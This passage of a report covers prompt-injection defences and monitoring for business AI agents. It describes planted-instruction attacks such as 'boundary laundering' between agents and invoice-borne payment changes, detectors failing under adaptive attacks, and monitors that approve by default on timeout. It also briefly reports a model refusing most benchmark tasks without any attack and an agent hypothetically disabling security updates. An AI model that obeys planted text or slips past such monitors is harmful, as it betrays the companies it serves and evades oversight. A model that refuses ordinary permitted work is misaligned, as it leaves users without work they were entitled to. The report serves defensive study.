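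In tests with GPT-4o and no policy checks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, no attacks succeeded against either. FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks with its policies on, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead grew from 8 percentage points to 16. These tests didn't use the restricted yes-or-no answers.

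The perfect security result depends partly on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and marking even one of them as trusted would let an attack through.

FIDES completed about as many tasks as CaMeL on the same model, but the two teams set their own policies, so the scores don't establish which design is better. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks FIDES failed with GPT-4o and judged most of the failures to be intended. The policy forbids the agent from reading a file and following its instructions, but many banking tasks require this, for example to schedule a payment.

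### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether several CaMeL agents are safe when they work together. A coordinating agent directed two others, one with access to a database and one that could send messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside address.

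The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, and a CaMeL agent treats its user's request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction as part of the request and added an email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. It resembles the attack on ServiceNow, where a simple agent passed a stranger's instructions to a powerful one.

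Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the values. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and set-up.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
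|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The task figures for Claude Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because the model refused the rest even without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's policies, which would have caused more refusals, so the drop in completed tasks comes only from separating plans from data.

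Task completion fell least for the strongest models, but they also had little security to gain in this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection, and it completed about a quarter fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL. The argument for protecting such a model depends on attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain, such as PromptArmor's newer ones.

A determined attacker might also find bugs in CaMeL's own software. Peters-Gill and colleagues note one known flaw, in which the interpreter can wrongly leave a value marked as trusted if untrusted data decides which branch of a program runs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists testing CaMeL against adaptive attackers as future work.

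CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express rules about the order of events. CaMeLoT maps every path the agent's planned program could take, then uses a model checker to search the map exhaustively for rule violations before anything runs. A company could require every plan to confirm a bank account change with the supplier before making it. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on seven unsafe plans they wrote for an agent that handles security alerts. It caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

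### Rules that need no labels

A company can get part of this protection by limiting what a single agent can do. Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta", because an agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find something secret and send it out. Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak attack, as did Agentforce in ForcedLeak, and removing any one would have stopped either leak.

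The trifecta covers data theft, so it doesn't quite fit the procurement agent, which can do harm by editing a record without sending anything out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two guideline, which Willison's series *Prompt injection* covered in November 2025, is broader. It says an agent may have at most two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision.

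The procurement agent does need all three. The company could split the agent's work between two sessions, with one reading the invoice and filling in a form, and the other using the form to make the payment. This helps only if the form can't carry instructions. If the first session can write free text that the second one reads, the planted instruction still reaches the second session, only later, as it did in Zenity's attack on agents' memory.

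Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have collected several such designs, which limit agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). For example, a support agent might only be able to choose from a few fixed replies. This design is crude, but a company can check it without reading code, and it is enough for many jobs.

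### Flexibility, policies and altered text

The most obvious objection to CaMeL is that it removes much of what makes an agent useful. If a user asks it to carry out a to-do list in an email, it can't plan the work, because the planner never sees the list. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined likewise happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In other cases, an agent requested data from one period, received data from another and carried on, because the program had no step for checking the period. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* adds that defences including CaMeL refused too much legitimate work on AgentDyn, the newer benchmark with longer tasks.

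Tallam and Miller point out that many requests in a company fall into a small set of recurring tasks, such as filing an expense report. A system can plan a task like invoice processing in advance, but often can't do the same for research or troubleshooting. A company could use a CaMeL-like system for the tasks that can be planned and a more flexible agent, without access to payments, for the rest.

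Someone also has to write the security policies. CaMeL's designers concede this, and Willison, who is otherwise enthusiastic, says he is "deeply nervous" about asking users to think about them. Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules in a company with hundreds of connected tools. They propose letting an agent read open data freely, asking for a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and requiring strict checks and approval for payments or outside email. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo's tools with three general policies, so writing them may be less work than it sounds. Deciding which data to trust, and when it is safe to relax a label, could take more work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the field's unmet needs.

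Attacks that only alter text are harder to defend against. If a manager asks for a summary of complaints about a supplier, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model leave out the worst ones. The agent takes no forbidden action, and Costa and colleagues don't count such cases as successful attacks, but the misled manager may still renew the contract. Tallam and Miller also warn that a summary could pass a hidden instruction on to an employee, who then follows it and forwards a file. They suggest scanning the agent's answers, but a scanner has the same weaknesses as any other filter. Showing the reader which passages came from outsiders would be more dependable, though the reader would still have to judge them.

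Data can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. If a program fetches a web page as many times as the value of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits. Limits on repeated calls would slow this leak, and for most companies it is a much smaller worry than a forged invoice.

### Use in commercial products

There is little public evidence that vendors have built these designs into cloud business software. Google and Microsoft have released research code for CaMeL and FIDES, but the published tests ran on benchmarks, not in customers' accounts. In 2025 Tallam and Miller still described CaMeL as an academic prototype. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, now works at AI Sequrity Company, which suggests some commercial interest.

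Bhagwatkar and colleagues, several of whom work at ServiceNow, say CaMeL takes a lot of work to implement and prefer a filter that rewrites each tool's output to remove instructions. With the filter, a GPT-4o agent completed 74.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, and every attack in the standard test failed. The filter is easier to install than CaMeL, but some attacks got through when the researchers adapted them to it. It also treated the harmless bill in the payment task as unsafe.

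A company that builds its own agent can adopt CaMeL's design today, but a customer of Copilot or Agentforce can't, because the vendor controls the program that runs the model. Tracking who wrote the data is another obstacle. When a stranger fills in a web form, the customer database would have to label the text as coming from a stranger and pass that label to every agent that reads it. Otherwise, the agent will receive the stranger's words as if the company had written them.

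## Detecting a misused agent from its behaviour

A company that rents an agent usually can't change how the agent handles untrusted text, but it can often watch what the agent does. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools. If planted text makes the procurement agent change a supplier's bank details, the change leaves a log entry, even though the agent's credential was valid. Anomaly detection is meant to find that entry among thousands of ordinary ones, if possible before a payment goes to the new account.

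### What a company can watch

A session is everything an agent does on one task or in one conversation. The fullest records of a session include the agent's reasons as well as its actions. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Uber uses to monitor AI agents on its employees' laptops. The system collects the user's requests, the model's written reasoning, every tool call with its inputs and results, and a list of installed connectors and software packages. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent opens a file of login keys and then contacts an outside website, the request explains neither action. An ordinary security tool would record both actions but not the request.

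Uber gets these records from files that coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code save on the laptop. A customer of cloud software gets only the records the vendor supplies. By default, AWS doesn't log reads and writes of an AgentCore agent's memory, according to Mitigant. Customers can turn on extra logging, but AWS removes the text from it, so they can see that someone wrote to an agent's memory but not what was written.

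Companies can also use older signals: how much data an account exports, which services its credentials call, and which network addresses its requests come from. These are better at detecting stolen credentials, like the Drift token that Okta refused, than a hijacked agent, which works from its usual machine and may need only one small call.

Detecting a misused agent depends heavily on whether the monitor can read the contents of the agent's tool calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), one detector received only the names of the tools, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the values. Given one attacked and one normal session, it scored the attacked one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the contents, the figure was 92%.

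Reading the contents adds a risk, because the monitor becomes another system that holds the company's mail and customer records. Uber keeps its records for 13 months, removes passwords and keys where it can, and lets only security staff see the rest. Microsoft lets customers of Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, connect an outside monitor. Customers can't choose which data the monitor receives, and some providers may store the data in another region.

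### Rules, baselines, learned habits and judges

The simplest method is a fixed rule that a person writes. Rules are fast and cost little to run, and staff can see why a rule flagged something. They work well when the thing to be detected has a recognisable form. For example, Uber scans prompts for text that looks like a password or key, and 206 of the 212 items it flagged were real.

A rule can also cover a whole session. It might forbid an agent from emailing anyone outside the company once it has opened a salary file, much as Noyan suggested for dangerous pairs of permissions. *VIGIL* (2026) tested such rules on recorded agent runs that contained 72 violations. The rules found 69, and about one alarm in ten was false. Two systems that check one action at a time, including Progent, missed about half of the violations. A language model that saw the full session did better than those two,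 but missed 24 violations that involved the order of events. However, somebody has to think of each rule beforehand.

A statistical baseline compares current activity with past activity, as with the personnel officer who suddenly opens 100 records. This works for quantities, but an agent's work is hard to reduce to a single number. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a method that turned each step of a run into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and looked for unusual averages. The method did poorly because one bad step in a long run barely changes the average.

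A model trained on records of normal sessions can learn the order in which steps usually occur. Software raises an alarm when a new session doesn't fit. Training needs no examples of attacks, so in principle the software can detect new kinds of attack. It can also raise false alarms when legitimate work is new.

Finally, a second language model can compare the agent's actions with the user's request and judge whether they serve it. This method comes closest to checking whether an allowed action fits the task, which access control does not do. In tests of Uber's system, which uses this method, judging cost 2.4 cents a task on average. At that price, 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $240, which a large company can afford. The bigger worry is that hostile text might fool the judge as well as the agent.

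### Elastic's rules for AgentCore

*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* is a fixed rule from Elastic, which sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks. Companies can run the rule on their own logs to check the prompts that people send to AgentCore agents. It raises an alarm if a prompt mentions the metadata service that supplies credentials, names AWS's secret keys, or combines common phrases for overriding an agent's instructions with words about secrets or sending data out.

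This rule covers the first step of AgentCorruption, in which researchers asked a chatbot to fetch its own credentials. It fires even if the model refuses, which is useful because a failed attempt still shows that someone is trying to get the credentials.

Elastic lists two sources of false alarms. Security staff may send such prompts to test an agent's defences, and ordinary text may legitimately discuss the metadata service or the format of AWS keys. An agent that helps software developers with AWS could therefore trigger the rule often. Elastic advises staff to read the whole prompt, and to exclude approved testers after confirming their identity. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate would vary greatly between a shop's chatbot and a developer's assistant.

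The rule examines only the prompt that the agent's caller sends, so it checks for direct prompt injection. It would miss an instruction hidden in an invoice, which reaches the model through a tool's result.

Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* covers stolen credentials. When a thief uses an agent's credentials, AWS's log attributes the activity to the agent's own role, so the rule looks at which services the role uses. According to a copy of the rule on detection.fyi, these roles normally call only AWS's language models, AgentCore itself and a few logging and monitoring services. A role that starts calling another service is worth investigating, and staff can check which network the request came from. Agents built to use other services cause false alarms, but staff can exclude them after checking. The rule is less suited to abuse that stays inside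 AgentCore, as much of AgentCorruption did.

### When an alarm can still stop the action

Elastic's first rule runs every ten minutes and the second every five. In Mitigant's safe copy of the Agent God Mode attack, the attack itself took less than a minute. Both rules can report an attack like this, but usually too late to prevent it. Their delay is still much shorter than the eleven days Cloudflare waited to hear about the Drift theft.

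Before a Copilot Studio agent starts work, Microsoft's software sends the agent's plan to the customer's monitor, along with the user's prompt, the chat history and the values for each tool. The monitor can approve the plan or stop the agent. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the company's own monitor, Defender, blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, tells the user and raises an alert. If the customer hasn't set up a particular connection, Defender still blocks the call, but the alert doesn't appear in Defender's portal.

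The outside monitor has one second to respond. If it doesn't respond in time, the agent continues as if the monitor had approved. This keeps a slow monitor from holding up everybody's work, but leaves agents unchecked whenever the monitor breaks down.

In Uber's tests of a language-model judge, a quick first screening settled about 41% of cases, in 2.3 seconds on average, and the rest took about 30 seconds each. A judge built this way would miss Microsoft's one-second deadline nearly every time, but a fixed rule or a small learned model could meet it easily.

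Uber's own system wasn't built to block. Its laptop software gathers records once an hour, so the passwords and keys it found in them had often already left the company. It also produced more of these alerts than staff could review by hand. Uber responded by also scanning prompts for passwords and keys before they reach the agent, when it can still stop them.

How much a delay in detection matters depends on the action. If the company pays suppliers once a day, an alarm ten minutes after the agent changes a supplier's bank details leaves plenty of time to change them back. Staff can replace an exposed key, though a thief may already have used it. They can't recall a contract that the agent has emailed to a competitor.

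Blocking also makes false alarms more disruptive, because a false block stops somebody's work, whereas a false report takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. A company can reduce this disruption by holding the action for a person to approve, but the volunteers Hossain and colleagues tested approved many unsafe requests even when they had good information.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal ones.

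True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

If each alarm took an analyst five minutes to check, the company would need more than ten people doing nothing else. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be a real attack, and the analysts could easily miss it. A better detection rate would hardly help, since even a perfect one would add only one true alarm every two days. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal call in 105,000.

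This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on normal activity produces far more false alarms than true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) notes that Stefan Axelsson described the problem for network intrusion detection in 2000, and examines eleven published evaluations of detectors for agents. In the tests that mixed good and bad runs, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. If half of the calls in such a test were malicious, 99.9% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be real.

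A company can improve the odds by having the detector classify whole sessions instead of single calls. Suppose each session contains 50 calls, so there are 20,000 sessions a day, and the ten malicious calls fall in ten different sessions.

| What the detector decides | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call on its own | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Each call on its own, with alarms then sorted by session | 976 | 9.5 | 1% |
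| Each session as a whole, with the same error rates | 20 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Only the 1,000 riskiest calls, if these include all ten malicious ones | 1 | 9.5 | 91% |

Sorting alarms by session saves almost no work if false alarms are scattered at random, because few sessions contain more than one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, with one unusual but harmless job setting off dozens, so sorting should save more work.

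Judging each session once helps far more, because it requires fifty times fewer decisions, each of which could be wrong. But the error rate would probably rise above 0.1%, because a long session has more places where something can look odd.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested whether combining alerts improves detection in a simulated cloud provider. The attacks were general ones and did not involve hijacked agents. Fixed signatures detected 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they detected 1%. A method that linked related alerts and scored them together detected 65% with at most one false alarm a day. A real cloud is probably messier than the simulation, but the gap is so large that combining alerts is likely to be worthwhile there too.

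Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, and the last row of the table shows that it also makes misuse easier to detect. If the procurement agent can do harm only by paying suppliers or editing their records, the monitor can ignore the agent's reads and check only those calls. Malicious calls then make up 1% of what the monitor examines instead of 0.001%, although their share of the company's total traffic is unchanged.

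### Experiments on hijacked agents

Researchers have measured the error rates of several detectors. The table applies each false-alarm rate to 20,000 normal sessions a day to give a rough estimate of daily false alarms.

| Detector and test | Attacks or anomalies detected | Normal sessions flagged | False alarms in 20,000 normal sessions | Were the attacks new to it? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
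| TraceAegis, on a simulated procurement agent | 93.3% | About 6% | About 1,200 | Yes | From records of completed calls |
| Skynet, on three public benchmarks | 89.4% | 0.89% | 178 | Yes | Usually within 0.6 seconds of a step |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 760 | It had no training on them | After the session |
| Zavrak's best detector, on RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 1,420 | New tasks, familiar kinds of attack | After the session |
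| Uber's ADR, on its own benchmark | 66.7% | None of 260 | Between none and about 230 | Partly | 18.5 seconds on average |

None of these figures comes from live company traffic. Nor do the rows rank the detectors, because each faced different attacks.

The closest test to the invoice example is *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). They built an agent that submits purchase requests for an imaginary car maker and recorded 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. In a normal run, the agent finds the item's category, then the budget and purchasing method, and then submits the request. TraceAegis learns from normal runs which tools follow which, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. TraceAegis flags a new run if its order is unfamiliar or its conditions don't hold.

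With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis detected 93.3% of the abnormal runs, compared with 49% for the same model without the learned habits. The false-alarm rate was about 6%, estimated from the published precision and a test set that was half abnormal. With a smaller language model, TraceAegis detected only 71.3% of the abnormal runs.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent in production at a technology company, where the company's own security testers planted the attacks. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with a disturbed sequence. In one attack, hidden text made the agent write its report before running the check that the report was supposed to describe, so each step looked normal and only the order was wrong. However, this agent had a fixed routine of five stages, which many office agents lack.

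Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, trained a detector on 4,494 normal runs and no attacks. It represents each run as a graph of which step led to which, and measures how far that graph is from the normal ones. It detected 89.4% of 808 attacks and failures, with 5 false alarms in 562 normal runs. It was weaker on indirect prompt injection than on more obvious attacks, because the injected runs looked more like normal work.

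The low false-alarm rate may also be misleading. The normal runs came from household tasks, science exercises and online shopping in simulated worlds, while the attacks came from other benchmarks, so the detector may partly have learned to tell one dataset from another. One of the benchmarks, ATBench, contains about as many safe runs as unsafe ones, and Zavrak tested detectors on both. The detector that did best on RAS-Eval found 64.3% of the unsafe ATBench runs and wrongly flagged 27.4% of the safe ones. Skynet found 82.7% of the unsafe runs, but its false-alarm rate wasn't measured on ATBench's safe runs. The methods differ, so this comparison isn't proof, but the false-alarm rate for an office agent could well be much higher than 0.89%.

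Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. All of them did about as well as chance. One had been almost perfect when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but it had mostly learned to recognise that benchmark's few fixed attack phrases. A vendor's test results may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a customer's own agents.

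Only AlignmentCheck transferred. It is a prompt from Meta that makes a language model act as judge. Nobody trained it on either benchmark, although Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of normal ones. On AgentDrift, with the same judge, it flagged 31.3% of harmless runs, some of them designed to resemble attacks. Even if 2% of sessions were hijacked, a disastrous rate for most companies, only about a third of its alarms would be real on AgentDojo and about a twentieth on AgentDrift.

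### Results from live traffic at Uber

Uber's system is the only one here with results from ordinary company use. It had been running for over ten months and was processing more than 10,000 sessions a day from over 7,200 computers when Li, Hu and colleagues described it. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were real but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them.

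That is a far better ratio than one in a hundred, and staff can work with it. But the most common real problem was an employee's password or key leaving the company, which happens fairly often. Li, Hu and colleagues describe other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare, so the 34% doesn't show how well the system finds hijacked agents. Nobody knows how many attacks in live traffic raised no alert.

Their benchmark contains 260 harmless tasks and 42 malicious ones, many based on Uber's experience. The system found 28 of the 42 and raised no false alarms. It found only one of the five attacks that abused permissions, the category closest to a hijacked agent with valid access, although five cases are too few for a firm conclusion. When the researchers sent every task to the slower judge, detection rose to about 80%, with two false alarms and an average delay of 28 seconds.

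Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. In practice, most false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as work on large codebases. Uber's agents are coding assistants on company laptops, so an agent that answers customers in cloud software could produce a different mix of false alarms.

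### Why normal activity is hard to define

Monitoring can often detect the use of a stolen password because the thief behaves differently from the owner. But a hijacked agent is still the same software with the same credential, and Microsoft (2026) warns that its harmful behaviour may stay entirely within its permissions. Monitoring therefore has to find something unusual in the work the agent does.

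An assistant that will do anything an employee asks has no single usual pattern. It may summarise one email in the morning and search 300 contracts in the afternoon. Zhang and colleagues therefore represented normal work as 150 separate patterns. When they reduced these to one, the detector missed roughly a third of the attacks and failures it had been catching. But having more patterns also gives an attack more ways to look normal.

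Normal behaviour also changes whenever the company adds a connector. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned them. With every name hidden, one detector flagged about 74% of harmless runs, up from 4.5%. The company would get these false alarms just after adding a connector, when staff are likely to blame the new tool and ignore the alarms. Training the detector with some names left blank partly remedies this, keeping the rate at 7% or below.

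An agent that does one job in a regular way is much easier to monitor. If the procurement agent compares invoices with purchase orders in the same way 200 times a day, a sudden edit to a supplier's record stands out. Elastic's rule for detecting stolen credentials depends on the same regularity, since most AgentCore roles call only a few services.

But if the agent never needs to edit a supplier's record, the company could simply take that permission away. Detection is then a backup in case somebody set the permissions too widely. It matters more for risky actions the agent does need, but it works less well there. If the agent updates bank details every week, a forged update follows the usual sequence and differs only in the account number. In one of Zavrak's tests, a detector found 87% of attacks that changed both the values sent to a tool and the tool's response, but only 37% of those that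 changed the values alone.

Decoys avoid the need to define normal activity. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent fake tools that no legitimate task requires. If the agent calls one, something is probably wrong. The system, which also uses other checks, raised an alarm on 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo's settings, and on all 125 that succeeded against GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs with GPT-4o-mini. These results are encouraging, but a decoy can't reveal an attack that needs only the agent's real tools, such as the change to the supplier's bank account.

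### Attackers who adapt

Most of these detection rates are for attackers who didn't know about the detector. Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the eleven evaluations they examined tested attackers who adapt. They also changed one feature of the planted text that some detectors relied on. One detector's rate fell from 77% to 3%, and another's fell to zero. They didn't check whether the altered attacks still fooled an agent, so these figures may overstate the danger. But the large drops fit what Nasr and colleagues found when they adapted attacks to text filters.

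A detector is harder to mislead if it depends on things the attacker can't easily change. AlignmentCheck's judge receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the documents the agent has read, so an attacker can't address it directly, though planted text can still reach it if the agent copies the text into a tool call. Uber's judge reads much more, which gives it more context but also exposes it to hostile text. Li, Hu and colleagues list this exposure among the system's risks. They rerun their tests before changing the model or its instructions, which guards against accidental damage but can't cover every new attack.

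## Surveys of companies and the advice of security agencies

A detector or a narrow permission protects only the companies that use it. Surveys are the main public source on what companies do. Government agencies and AI developers have also published advice for companies.

### How many agents companies monitor

In February, Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reported from a survey that large firms in the US and UK do not actively monitor or secure 47% of their AI agents. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) covered the same survey but put the share at 53%. The two figures add up to 100, so one of them may mistakenly be the share of agents that companies do monitor.

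Gravitee's version, in which 47% of agents are unmonitored rather than 53%, fits its other numbers better. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) gives the unmonitored share in five industries, from 42.4% in healthcare to 50.1% in manufacturing, all below 53%. Gravitee also estimates that 1.5 million agents are unmonitored. According to CSO Online, that estimate starts from an average of 36.9 agents at each of about 85,250 companies with at least 250 employees, or 3.15 million agents in total. 47% of that total is 1.48 million, which is closer to Gravitee's estimate than the 1.67 million that 53% would give.

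The polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people in December 2025, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK. They were chief information officers, vice-presidents of engineering and people in similar jobs, according to IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026). They should know what their own teams have built, but may know much less about an agent that the sales department switched on inside rented software.

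The 47% is therefore an average of executives' estimates, not a count of agents. It also combines monitoring and securing, though a company can monitor an agent without securing it. The true share could well be higher, because executives can't include agents they don't know about. In April the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, reported that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems.

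### Agents' identities and access

The best-known figure on logs comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. The figure is from an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

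Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) words the result differently, reporting that 68% could not "very clearly" distinguish agents from people. If respondents could also answer "somewhat clearly", the 68% may include companies whose logs are usable but imperfect. The survey seems to have used such a scale, since it also reports that 22% apply their access rules to agents "very consistently". It is safer to conclude that about a third of respondents were confident they could tell the two apart. The 228 respondents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six points.

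The Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), attributes the problem to how agents log in. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% use shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under an employee's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% give agents their own identities and 12% aren't sure which method they use. The figures overlap because many organisations use more than one method.

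The explanation makes sense, because an agent that uses a borrowed login is hard to identify in the log. Shared accounts also make it harder to stop an agent. The most common way to contain an agent, used by 49% of organisations, was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens. If three agents and a payroll program share an account, disabling it to stop one agent also stops the other two and the payroll program.

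Seventy-four percent of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. This is the share of respondents who hold that view, not the share of agents with too much access, and someone who has seen two badly configured agents could agree just as someone who has seen two hundred could. Many companies would struggle to give a better figure. TechRadar's *Love and hate* reports that in a survey of 353 IT professionals by SailPoint, another identity company, nearly half of IT teams didn't fully know what their agents were accessing.

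Software could count excess permissions directly by comparing what each agent is allowed to do with what it has done, though an agent may need some of its unused permissions only once a year. Woo (2026), in *2026 State of AI Security*, describes research by Orca Security that comes closer to this approach, using data that Orca's security platform collected from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Such data doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, but it covers only organisations that use the platform.

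In a survey that Strata Identity paid for, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata sells identity software, so it gains from alarming answers, and a sponsor can influence results through the choice of questions without falsifying anything. Still, admitting to a weakness is embarrassing, so it seems unlikely that most of these respondents had good controls.

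### What incident rates measure

Surveys also ask whether companies have had an incident, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

| Survey | What counted as an incident | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | A security or privacy incident involving agents, experienced or suspected, in the past year | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April | An incident related to agents in the past year | 65% |
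| Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) | An incident related to AI, confirmed or suspected | 60% |
| The same Teleport survey | An incident related to AI, confirmed | 35% |

Teleport's figure rises from about a third of organisations to well over half when it includes suspected incidents. Gravitee's 88% also includes suspected incidents, and its examples include agents that acted on outdated information, a mistake that doesn't require an attacker. None of these figures shows how many companies had an agent hijacked.

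A high incident rate can even be a sign of better monitoring, because companies that monitor their agents will find incidents that others miss. An incident may also prompt a company to start monitoring. Gravitee reports the share of unmonitored agents and the incident rate for three industries. Healthcare had the smallest unmonitored share, at 42.4%, and the highest incident rate, at over 90%. The figures were 47.2% and 88.7% in financial services, and 46.0% and 87.3% in travel and transport. These differences are small enough to be chance.

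The surveys also leave out the number of attacks. Suppose one company stopped 999 attacks out of 1,000 and another stopped one out of two. Both would report having had an incident, although the first has far better defences. To measure prevention, researchers would need to know how many attacks each company faced, including those it never noticed.

### How much of a company zero trust covers

A company can truthfully say it has adopted zero trust after applying it to only part of its systems. Gartner (2024) surveyed 303 security leaders in the last quarter of 2023 and concluded that a typical zero-trust strategy covers half or less of an organisation's environment. Only 16% of respondents expected theirs to cover three-quarters or more, while 11% expected it to cover less than a tenth.

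Gartner also announced that 63% of organisations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. This figure is hard to interpret because the survey Gartner describes included only leaders whose organisations had adopted zero trust or planned to. The figures on coverage are more useful because they concern the adopters.

According to Gartner analyst John Watts, a typical zero-trust strategy mitigates a quarter or less of a company's overall risk. He was judging risk in general, before agents were common in business software, so his figure doesn't mean that zero trust would stop a quarter of attacks on agents. Of the leaders surveyed, 56% said they were pursuing zero trust mainly because the industry considers it best practice. They may be right to pursue it, but their reason for doing so makes its popularity weak evidence that it works.

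For its *2026 Zero Trust Report*, produced with the technology company HPE, Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed organisations about universal zero-trust network access, which applies the same access checks to people wherever they connect from. Of the organisations surveyed, 82% thought it essential and 17% had fully implemented it. They rated the effectiveness of their zero trust at 6 out of 10. This survey and Gartner's can't show whether coverage has grown since 2023, because Gartner asked about the share of a company's environment that zero trust covered.

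Partial coverage is a particular problem for agents because they connect systems. If an agent used five systems, and zero trust had an independent 50% chance of covering each, all five would be covered only about 3% of the time. Real coverage isn't random, since a sensible company protects its payment system first. But an agent can still carry a planted instruction from an unprotected system into a protected one, where the agent's login is valid.

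### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May 2026 guidance that included the procurement scenario, comes from cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, a group of five countries that share intelligence. ASD's ACSC and its partners divide the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access or an attacker impersonates it. An email assistant that can write to any inbox is one example.
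- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only when an agent starts. An attacker who takes over one of its components later can keep using the old approval.
- Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require restarts. Prompt injection belongs here too.
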